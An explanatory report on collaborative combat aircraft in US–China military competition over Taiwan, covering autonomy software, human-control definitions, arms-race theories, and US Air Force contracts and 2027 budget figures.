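# Autonomous combat aircraft and military competition in the Indo-Pacific

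## The aircraft, the states and the terms

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters. Software flies the aircraft, while a person, usually the pilot of one of those fighters, assigns its tasks and decides whether to fire. The United States, China and several US allies are developing or buying such aircraft, some to operate from runways and some from ships, and their planners most often have a war over Taiwan in mind.

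The US Air Force has published more than anyone else about its version, which it calls the CCA programme. Two designs are going into production after contracts in June 2026: the FQ-42A from General Atomics, which also makes the MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the FQ-44A from Anduril, a much younger company. F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed aircraft. Prototypes carried an extra Y, as Military Times explained, and test reports still use it.

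The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the Air Force's possible missions for the aircraft, including air-to-air combat, ground strikes, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. A fighter carries only a few missiles, and its pilot takes a risk every time the aircraft gets close enough to use them. Two CCAs flying ahead add missiles and sensors, and make it harder for an opponent to pick out the crewed aircraft. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, has said that confusing enemy aircraft is part of the point. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. The nearer-term target is now at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

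Air Force officials expect a CCA to cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. They want it to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing some in combat, though they intend to reuse the aircraft. An F-35A costs more than $80 million, so a CCA at a third of that price would still cost more than $25 million, and a commander with a few dozen of them might not treat them as expendable.

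The MQ-9 Reaper is easy to confuse with a CCA, but a pilot and a sensor operator in a ground station steer it over a satellite link and fire its weapons themselves. It has a propeller, cruises at about 370 kilometres an hour and is best suited to airspace where it is unlikely to come under fire. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) explained that the pilot of a crewed jet acts as mission commander for a CCA, while onboard software handles navigation, manoeuvre, the merging of sensor data and the use of weapons. The Reaper's radio link therefore carries steering commands and camera pictures, while the CCA's carries short instructions. That should make a CCA less dependent on a fast, unbroken connection, which matters against an opponent who jams radio signals.

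A one-way attack drone resembles a slow cruise missile. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in the thousands, flies to coordinates that its crew loads before launch and explodes there. It sells for a small fraction of the price of a CCA, and it flies without direction from a pilot and does not need to land.

### One sortie, from take-off to landing

The aircraft uses two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps it flying safely during take-off, navigation and landing. Mission autonomy determines how it carries out a task, such as how to search, hold formation or position for a shot. The following description combines several tests because the Air Force has not published a full account of any single sortie.

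According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a person tells the aircraft to go, and the mission autonomy software then commands the flight autonomy software to take off. Once airborne, the flight autonomy adjusts the throttle and control surfaces to follow the planned path, and the mission autonomy changes the path if necessary. Shield AI, one of the companies that write this software, claims that its product can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions without human help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) quoted this claim from the company's release.

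Near the fight, the pilot of the crewed jet takes over the tasking. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes an F-22 pilot doing this with a YFQ-44A in October 2026. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres, or whose software flew them, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Older trials at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where testers use the XQ-58, another uncrewed jet, as a stand-in, show some of what a mission layer might do at this stage. The testers started with basic navigation and safety checks. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* reports that they later moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond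 visual range, and tried both software that followed hand-written rules and software that had learned its tactics through trial and error in training.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital" target, which existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force stressed in its summary that a human kept oversight of the weapon's release. By December the other design, the YFQ-42, had also launched an AIM-120, as Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. After a launch, the aircraft returns to base and its flight autonomy lands it.

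The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a US government-owned standard for the interface between mission software and flight software. Any mission software that meets the standard can connect to the flight software of any aircraft that meets it. Anduril demonstrated this in February 2026, when a YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's software, switched in mid-air to Anduril's own, and repeated the same test points without landing. The Air Force wants the arrangement partly for commercial reasons. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, officials presented it as protection against dependence on one supplier. It also lets a company update tactics without changing the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. The drawback, presumably, is that a crew may find its uncrewed partner behaving differently after an update,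 even though the aircraft looks the same.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

With a human *in* the loop, a weapon doesn't fire until a person has chosen the target. The MQ-9 is the standard example. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can choose a target and fire while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow, but the crew can halt the firing. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. Israel's Harpy, a small explosive drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal that matches its library, then dives on the source. Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s.

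US policy uses different terms, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 definition is nearly the same, and it covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes an example from the definition, "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves toward a target that a person picked.

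The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

The Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous, meaning that they carry out tasks under software control while a person selects the targets for attack. The term does not specify who flies the aircraft, so it covers both the hand-flown Reaper and the self-flying CCA. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave remotely operated armed drones as its example of a semi-autonomous system, which is consistent with the directive. Janes reported that Jason Levin, an engineering executive at Anduril, told reporters the YFQ-44A flies its mission plan with an operator "on the loop" but not in it. He was talking about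 taxiing, steering and landing. In the Air Force's account of the July test, a human was still in charge of weapons release. Both descriptions can be true of the same flight, but a reader who sees only Levin's could easily conclude that the aircraft chooses its own targets.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that officials and commentators routinely use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. The definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

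### The distances

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour crosses it in under nine minutes, and China has dozens of airfields from which its fighters can reach the island without refuelling. US aircraft have much further to go. Kadena, the main US air base near Taiwan, is on the Japanese island of Okinawa, whose capital, Naha, is about 630 kilometres from Taipei. Guam, the closest US territory with a large air base, is about 2,750 kilometres from Taipei, or about three hours each way at the same speed.

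Okinawa lies on the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo. Guam lies well east of it.

Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly out, fight and still get home. A US Air Force chart from May 2025 lists both CCA designs with a radius of more than 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometres), slightly more than the F-35A's. That is easily enough to reach Taiwan from Okinawa, but less than half the distance from Guam. The aircraft must therefore either take off from nearby bases, which Chinese missiles can reach, or refuel in the air from tankers, which are large, slow targets.

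Under a concept called agile combat employment, the Air Force plans to move from a few big bases to a network of small, dispersed ones. The Congressional Research Service sees CCAs operating from these bases to add sensors and long-range weapons. In August 2026 in Ohio, the Air Force tried out portable command posts from five suppliers for controlling uncrewed aircraft from rough airstrips. Both CCA designs still need a runway. Shield AI's planned X-BAT, a jet about the size of an F-16, would take off vertically from a trailer, though as of early 2026 the company was showing a scale model.

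Ships that launch aircraft can move, so they are harder to hit than Kadena and can sail to where the fuel problem is smaller. The US Navy has started with an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, which should relieve the fighters that now refuel other carrier aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Navy plans 76 of them, and its officials call the MQ-25 a "pathfinder" for uncrewed aircraft in other roles. China has built the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with a catapult that can launch fixed-wing drones.

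### What each state wants

The United States wants to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan and to keep its forces able to operate in the western Pacific if deterrence fails. It sells Taiwan arms and has long left open whether it would fight to defend the island. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, officials presented human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task and each acts on what the other does, as a deterrent that would show adversaries that challenging US airpower is futile.

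China regards Taiwan as its territory and has never renounced using force to take it. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to be able to take or blockade the island while keeping US ships and aircraft at a distance. Taiwan wants to keep governing itself. It cannot match the PLA aircraft for aircraft, so it puts much of its effort into deterring an invasion by making the likely losses look too heavy.

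Japan has to defend a string of small islands that ends at Yonaguni, about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and it hosts the US bases that a war would probably involve. It wants the US alliance to hold, and its shrinking population gives it another reason to want aircraft without pilots. Australia is far from the Taiwan Strait. It aims to keep hostile forces away from its northern approaches and to have allies that can help.

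South Korea's main threat is North Korea, and many in Seoul would rather stay out of a war over Taiwan. South Korea also wants to sell weapons abroad. India has no alliance with the United States. Its Himalayan border with China is disputed, and soldiers on both sides died there in 2020. Its rival Pakistan flies Chinese-built fighters, and India wants to build more of its own arms.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

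Officials and analysts tend to defend these aircraft with three claims, which often arrive together and need separate tests.

One explanation for the purchases is rivalry between states. Another, found in the CRS briefing, is that the US Air Force has been shrinking since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much, and would want cheaper jets even without a rival. Theories of arms competition help frame the question, but they are loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact. Budgets and audits show what governments spend and how late the aircraft are, but seldom why anyone wanted them. For China, the evidence is mostly official announcements and imagery, and the PLA controls much of what outsiders see.

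Another claim is that alliances add real capability. An allied aircraft adds capability if it can exchange data with the others, has somewhere to land and missiles to carry, and has its government's permission to take part. Agreements between governments are promises that may produce no aircraft for years. Wargames and combat models can estimate what allies might contribute in a war, but their results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions about missile stocks, bases and political decisions.

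The last claim, and the hardest to pin down, is that human-machine teaming which crews can trust is a strategic requirement, meaning that a state must have it to deter or win. Teaming could be useful but not required, since a state might get by with more missiles or ordinary drones. Crews could also trust a machine too much or too little, so researchers speak of calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Among the evidence, policy texts set out what officials intend, but officials can change or waive them. Flight trials use real aircraft, but testers choose the conditions and the public mostly hears about the successes. Experiments on people measure trust directly, though usually in a simulator where nobody can die. In combat the danger is real, but most accounts come from the combatants or the manufacturers, and they mostly involve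 remotely piloted or one-way drones.

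## Theories of why rivals buy the same weapons

Two states can buy the same weapon because each fears the other. They can also buy it for reasons that have little to do with their rivalry, such as wanting more aircraft for their money or having drawn the same lesson from someone else's war. The purchases look much alike from outside, so it helps to state each explanation precisely enough that evidence could count against it.

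### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority can enforce agreements between states, so each provides for its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe. The others respond, and all may end up with more weapons and no more security. This can happen even if no state wants war. For example, Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

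Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He drew an example from the western Pacific, which also concerns planners now. After the United States took the Philippines, it could not defend them without also threatening Japan. The two governments eased the problem in a 1922 treaty, in which Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This worked for a while, but by 1941, when Japan was pushing toward Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, the dilemma could no longer be solved.

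A CCA is hard to see as purely defensive because its possible missions include ground strikes, and an aircraft with the range to reach Taiwan from Okinawa can also reach airfields on the Chinese coast. Jervis argued that weapons an enemy can easily destroy on the ground create pressure to use them early, while weapons that are vulnerable only after launch do not. Commanders may accept losing CCAs in the air, but while the aircraft sit on runways that Chinese missiles can reach, the pressure to use them early is much the same as for crewed fighters.

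It is less clear whether uncrewed jets favour the attacker or the defender. Jervis wrote that early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested a state interested only in defence should buy $20,000 missiles instead of multi-million-dollar fighter-bombers. Later studies cast doubt on that, and he declined to give a verdict.

The security dilemma also assumes that both sides would accept the status quo. China has never renounced force against Taiwan, so some American buying might be a response to Beijing's stated aims, in which case reassurance would not remove the reason for it. Jervis also recognized the mistake of treating an aggressor as a state that only wants security. British leaders in the 1930s, worried about provoking Germany, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. An analyst who explains the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by the security dilemma is therefore taking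 a position on Chinese aims, even if it is unstated.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the process of action and reaction into a pair of equations. Let x be one state's yearly spending on some class of weapon, in billions of dollars, and y its rival's:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

The left-hand side is the rate at which a state's spending changes. The term ay is its reaction to the rival, which is stronger when a is larger. The term mx, which Richardson called fatigue, slows spending because heavy spending wears a country out. The constant g is whatever pushes spending up even when the rival spends nothing. Both states have the same a, m and g here to keep the arithmetic simple.

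Suppose m = 0.5 and g = 10. If neither state reacts to the other, a = 0 and spending stops changing when 0.5x = 10, so x = 20. If a = 0.3 instead, x still equals y because the two states are identical, and spending stops changing when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, so x = 50. Each state spends 50 instead of 20, so 30 of the 50 is due to rivalry. Richardson interpreted g as grievance, so some of the other 20 may also be due to hostility.

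Spending settles at g/(m − a), which climbs steeply as a approaches m. It is 100 at a = 0.4 and 200 at a = 0.45. Once a exceeds m, spending never settles. At a = 0.6, each side adds more in response to the other than fatigue takes away, and its spending x grows by 0.1x + 10 a year. Starting from 20, spending passes 100 after about five years and 200 after about nine, and it keeps accelerating until money runs out or something else intervenes, possibly a war. If the states differ, spending settles when the product of their reaction terms is less than the product of their fatigue terms, so a nervous state facing a placid one can still reach a balance.

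Spending can run away without hostility. If g is −10, meaning that both governments are content, and a stays at 0.6, spending still runs away when both start above 100 and shrinks when both start below it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent "is really only defensiveness".

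The outcome also depends on what planners react to. Richardson tried a version of his model in which each state responds to the gap between the two forces instead of the size of the rival's force. In the symmetric case the gap is zero, so spending settles at 20 again and rivalry adds nothing. He thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. Either version is plausible for uncrewed aircraft. An air force that wants as many CCAs as China has is reacting to the gap, while one that wants enough missiles to shoot down all of China's CCAs is reacting to the size of China's force.

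Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and he estimated that reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year, well above the threshold for a runaway arms race. The equations fit the data very well, but there were only four data points.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of the Richardson type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on the measure of spending used, and researchers have not settled whether the coefficient m represents fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state moves toward a planned force.

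Smith also describes a more basic problem, that a state's level of spending alone doesn't show whether it is reacting to its rival. In the example above, a state that ignores its rival entirely (a = 0, g = 25) also settles at 50. If the rival stopped spending, the reacting state would drift back to 20, while the other would stay at 50. Growth can mislead in the same way, because a domestic arms industry can produce an exponential rise by itself, and so can two states that are both responding to a third.

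*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates a hypothetical hegemon and a hypothetical rising nation competing in autonomous systems. Such a simulation can show what follows if rivals react to each other, but researchers must first find that reaction in real budgets.

### Explanations that need no rival

Some scholars reject the action-reaction account altogether. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who argued from the histories of individual weapons that national armaments policy mostly follows internal demands. On this view, a service wants to keep its missions and budget, manufacturers want orders, and both can use the rival as a justification. The CCA's design gives this view some support. Fighter pilots have long dominated the Air Force, and it has chosen an uncrewed jet that takes its tasks from a fighter pilot.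 But the choice also has a good military reason, since a nearby pilot can direct the aircraft when an enemy jams links to distant bases. The Air Force's insistence on A-GRA is also hard to explain as a favour to industry, because A-GRA weakens any one supplier's hold.

The price of crewed fighters is a simpler explanation. If the price rises by 5 per cent a year in real terms and the budget stays flat, the number of aircraft the budget buys halves in about 14 years. An air force in that position will look for something cheaper. The long decline in the size of the US fleet fits this explanation. But rivalry still matters, because an air force with no serious opponent could let its fleet shrink. When officials explain why the number of aircraft matters so much, they point to the size of China's forces.

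States also draw lessons from other countries' wars, often the wrong ones. Jervis recounts how Bismarck's quick victories persuaded European governments that the next war would be short and cheap, and how the trench warfare of the First World War then persuaded Britain and France that defence would keep the advantage. Today the obvious source of lessons about drones is the war in Ukraine, but most of the drones there are far smaller or slower than a CCA and cost far less. A state simply copying Ukraine would buy those drones in bulk, so purchases of jet-powered CCAs need further explanation.

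In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked in the Pentagon, argues that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and change, and few navies mastered them. Rich states quickly adopt expensive innovations that fit existing habits, while younger or more flexible organisations tend to be the first to adopt cheap ones that disrupt careers and routines.

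A CCA is moderately expensive, but its organisational demands may be harder to meet. Squadrons have to train with uncrewed aircraft, commanders have to decide when to accept losing them, and pilots have to supervise them while flying their own jets. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, takes a similar view of military AI in general. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described an "adoption competition" won by the side whose organisational culture takes up the technology best. The theory is better at explaining who will field these aircraft and how soon than why anyone wants them, since a state can have the money and flexibility to adopt a CCA and still see no use for one.

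### Cutting safety to finish first

Rivalry might also affect how carefully states build their weapons. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

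When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses its safety level s by weighing its chance of winning against the risk of disaster. Cutting safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n for n teams. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same μ and e, it is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

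In this model, disaster is more likely when rivals can see each other's capabilities. For the same two bitter rivals, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

Several of these assumptions fit weapons procurement badly. Competition in aircraft has no fixed end point, and a state that fields a CCA a year after its rival has not lost for good. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, whereas a CCA that crashes on landing mostly hurts its owner, which gives the owner a reason to be careful. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues, in discussing nuclear warning systems, that militaries test what they buy because they want it to work, and a system with large safety flaws doesn't work well.

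The assumption that speed trades against safety does fit some military aircraft programmes. During development of the V-22, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like a plane, four crashes killed 30 service members. Schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19. Scharre, who recounts the case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), also notes that the F-35 went into production before its first test flight. However, the V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which shows that militaries can skimp on testing even when no rival is close behind.

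The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is closer to weapons procurement because each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised that player's chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's general taste for risk made a detectable difference. In exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis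 and not in another. The participants were individuals playing for modest stakes, so the study is weak evidence about how defence ministries behave. It does suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when they endanger only themselves.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched firms that pause when their technology is only a little beyond what safety research can handle, and race when it is far beyond. According to the paper, the result might extend to competition between the United States and China. For combat aircraft, the closest thing to a shared catastrophe is a mistaken shot that starts or widens a war. If the racing logic applies to any part of a CCA programme, it probably applies more to the software that identifies targets and supports the decision to fire than to the software that lands the aircraft.

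### The dispute over "arms race"

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, German scholars who belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, predicted that autonomous weapons were "bound to foment an arms race". They based this on Cold War experience and the spread of remotely controlled drones, and expected crises to become less stable as a result. Officials have also spoken of an arms race, usually to argue for faster development. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, warned about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

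Scharre argues in a 2021 article that the label "arms race" is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He also uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires two or more states to have abnormal growth in military spending caused by their competition. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. By comparison, AI research accounted for about $5 billion of a US defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent. In the interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and still rejected the label.

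He prefers the term "security dilemma", partly because he thinks talk of a race does harm, since states that believe they are in one may cut corners on testing. He does accept the term "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Each side would automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other, until people lost control of the pace.

Half of this argument applies to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, which is a fair objection to calling competition between chatbots an arms race. But CCAs are weapons, and analysts can count them. The spending test is hard to apply to CCAs because spending on any new programme starts at zero and grows rapidly. The test makes sense only for a state's total military spending, of which CCAs are a small part. Wallace's definition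 also excludes growth caused by domestic pressure. Calling the CCA competition an arms race in his sense therefore assumes that rivalry is driving it, so the label can't be used as evidence for that claim.

Scharre's worry about the language has more force in 2026 than when he wrote. Lawfare quotes an order in which Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, says that military AI will be a race, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that reasoning like this could push officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than trail a rival, though it is about systems far more powerful than anything in a CCA. Hegseth's order doesn't show that anyone has skipped a test, but it takes a position that Horowitz's argument gives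 militaries reason to avoid.

### What each theory predicts

Officials' stated reasons for buying a weapon are the weakest of the tests below, because naming a rival helps to win funding whatever the real motive. A stated reason is more informative when it doesn't help the official's case. Dates are better evidence, but aircraft take years to develop, so an order placed after a rival's parade may have been decided on before it.

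| Explanation | Timing | Design | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma and Richardson's reaction | Orders rise after a rival's moves and slow when the rival slows | Suited to the rival's particular forces and to the distances involved | Specific enemy aircraft and missiles |
| Service and industry interests | Orders follow budget cycles and expiring contracts, whatever the rival does | Preserves existing roles and suppliers | The rival in speeches, jobs and fleet size in budget debates |
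| Price of crewed fighters | Orders come as the crewed fleet shrinks | Cheap and simple, with interest fading if the price climbs | Cost per aircraft |
| Lessons from other wars | Unconnected states order soon after the same war | Resembles whatever worked there | That war |
| Adoption capacity | Rich and flexible forces move first | Weaker states buy simpler versions or different weapons | No clear prediction |
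| Safety racing | Testing shrinks and fielding dates move up after a rival's advance | Less-tested software, especially for identifying targets | Fear of falling behind |

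## US budgets, contracts and audits

US budgets, contracts and audits are the easiest place to start checking those predictions because so many of them are public. But the Air Force classifies the price of a CCA, and much of the money officials have announced depended on votes Congress had not taken by early December 2026.

### The June 2026 contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish developing the FQ-42 and FQ-44 and begin producing them. It had chosen the same two companies in April 2024 to build prototypes, but before the production decision it reopened the competition to all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that schedule, cost and performance decided the outcome, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's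 *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. He said a YFQ-42A crash in April played no part.

The contracts cover the first three lots, or production batches. In the U.S. Air Force announcement, Secretary Troy Meink said the aim was over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and the service repeated its longer-term figure of about 1,000. Helfrich would not say how many aircraft each lot contains or how the two companies will share them, but said the split will depend partly on how well each delivers. No other company can join Increment 1, the Air Force's name for this first version of the aircraft. Others can bid for Increment 2, whose requirements the service has not yet settled.

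Keeping two producers gives the Air Force some bargaining power, and a fallback if a fault grounds one design. It also requires two production lines and two sets of spare parts for a fleet that will be small at first. If the first lot is 30 to 40 aircraft, as outside estimates suggest, an even split would give each factory 15 to 20.

The contracts came four months ahead of schedule and about 26 months after the Air Force picked its prototype makers, which is fast by Pentagon standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the costliest US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The comparison favours the CCA programme because it has not yet delivered anything to a combat unit. The GAO report has no individual assessment of the CCA programme, so public information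 about its price and progress comes mostly from the people running it.

The Air Force orders aircraft separately from signing a production contract. Helfrich said it would award the first lot once Congress approved its fiscal 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*.

### Software sold separately

In a traditional fighter programme, the aircraft's maker usually also controls its software, so the air force must go back to that company for changes. For the CCA, the Air Force buys the mission autonomy software under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately".

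Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace can compete for work under a six-year contract. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received initial funding, for a six-month phase in which each tries to bring its software as close as possible to the standard for initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit could use the aircraft operationally. When that phase ends, around mid-December 2026, the Air Force plans to keep one or two of the three for another six months. It wants a single primary supplier by summer 2027.

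The Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies at any time during the contract. Helfrich described plans for a large fly-off at about the three-year mark, after which the Air Force could switch suppliers.

Under unusual payment terms, the U.S. Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a vendor's software provides combat capability that meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback. This gives pilots some say over a product they would have to rely on, though the announcement did not state how much of the fee is at stake. Pilots are more likely to notice clumsy software than software that fails once in several hundred sorties, so testing will have to find the rare failures.

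None of this would work without A-GRA, the government-owned interface standard. Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to search an area to the north. In outline, the work divides like this:

1. The mission autonomy software, from whichever vendor holds the licence, works out a search pattern.
2. It turns the next part of the pattern into a request, such as a position, height and speed, and sends it to the flight autonomy software in the format that A-GRA sets.
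3. The flight autonomy software, which comes with the aircraft, checks the request against what that airframe can safely do, then moves the throttle and control surfaces.
4. It reports the aircraft's position, fuel and condition in the same format, and the mission software plans its next step.

These messages are illustrative, but the division of labour matches the Air Force's description. Neither company needs to see the other's code. No company can alter the standard to shut out a competitor, and the Air Force requires every vendor in the pool to keep complying with it.

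Even with a shared format, software tuned to one aircraft's turning radius and fuel consumption may fly the other badly until engineers adjust and retest it. If an aircraft using one company's mission software and another's flight software behaves incorrectly, each company has a reason to blame the other, and the Air Force will need enough expertise of its own to settle the dispute. Anduril builds one of the airframes, the FQ-44, and is also competing to supply software for both. If it won, the Air Force would depend on one company for both the airframe and the software of the FQ-44, although A-GRA would still let it switch to another company's software.

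### What the 2027 request buys

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the US Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs, the programme's first request for procurement money. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, it also asked for $150 million in advance funding for the 2028 purchase and $1.37 billion for research and development. It had already spent almost $1.91 billion on development since fiscal 2024. The magazine's 2027 total of $2.37 billion excludes the advance funding. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* gives a total of $2.7 billion, presumably because the service counts some related items.

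The budget documents don't give the number of aircraft. Helfrich said the price was classified but met or beat the goal of one-third the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. The magazine estimated that the request would cover about 40 aircraft at just under $25 million each. An analyst quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) estimated 30, since early aircraft in a production run usually cost more than later ones. The request also has to cover initial spare parts. The table shows how the number of aircraft changes with the price.

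| Price per aircraft | Aircraft from $996.5 million | Aircraft if a tenth goes on spares | Cost of 150 | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | about 50 | about 45 | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| $25 million | about 40 | about 36 | $3.75 billion | $25 billion |
| $30 million | about 33 | about 30 | $4.5 billion | $30 billion |

At $25 million to $30 million each, 1,000 aircraft would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. The Air Force requested $30.64 billion for 2027 to buy aircraft of every kind. At the 2027 rate of about $1 billion a year, buying them all would take 25 to 30 years.

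Meeting the nearer targets would also require much larger budget requests soon. If the first lot brings 33 to 40 aircraft, the other two lots must average 55 to 59 each to reach 150, at $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a lot. Growing from 150 aircraft at the end of the decade to the 500 that officials now want by 2032 would mean buying 350 more in two or three years, at roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year. No published budget includes that much for the CCA.

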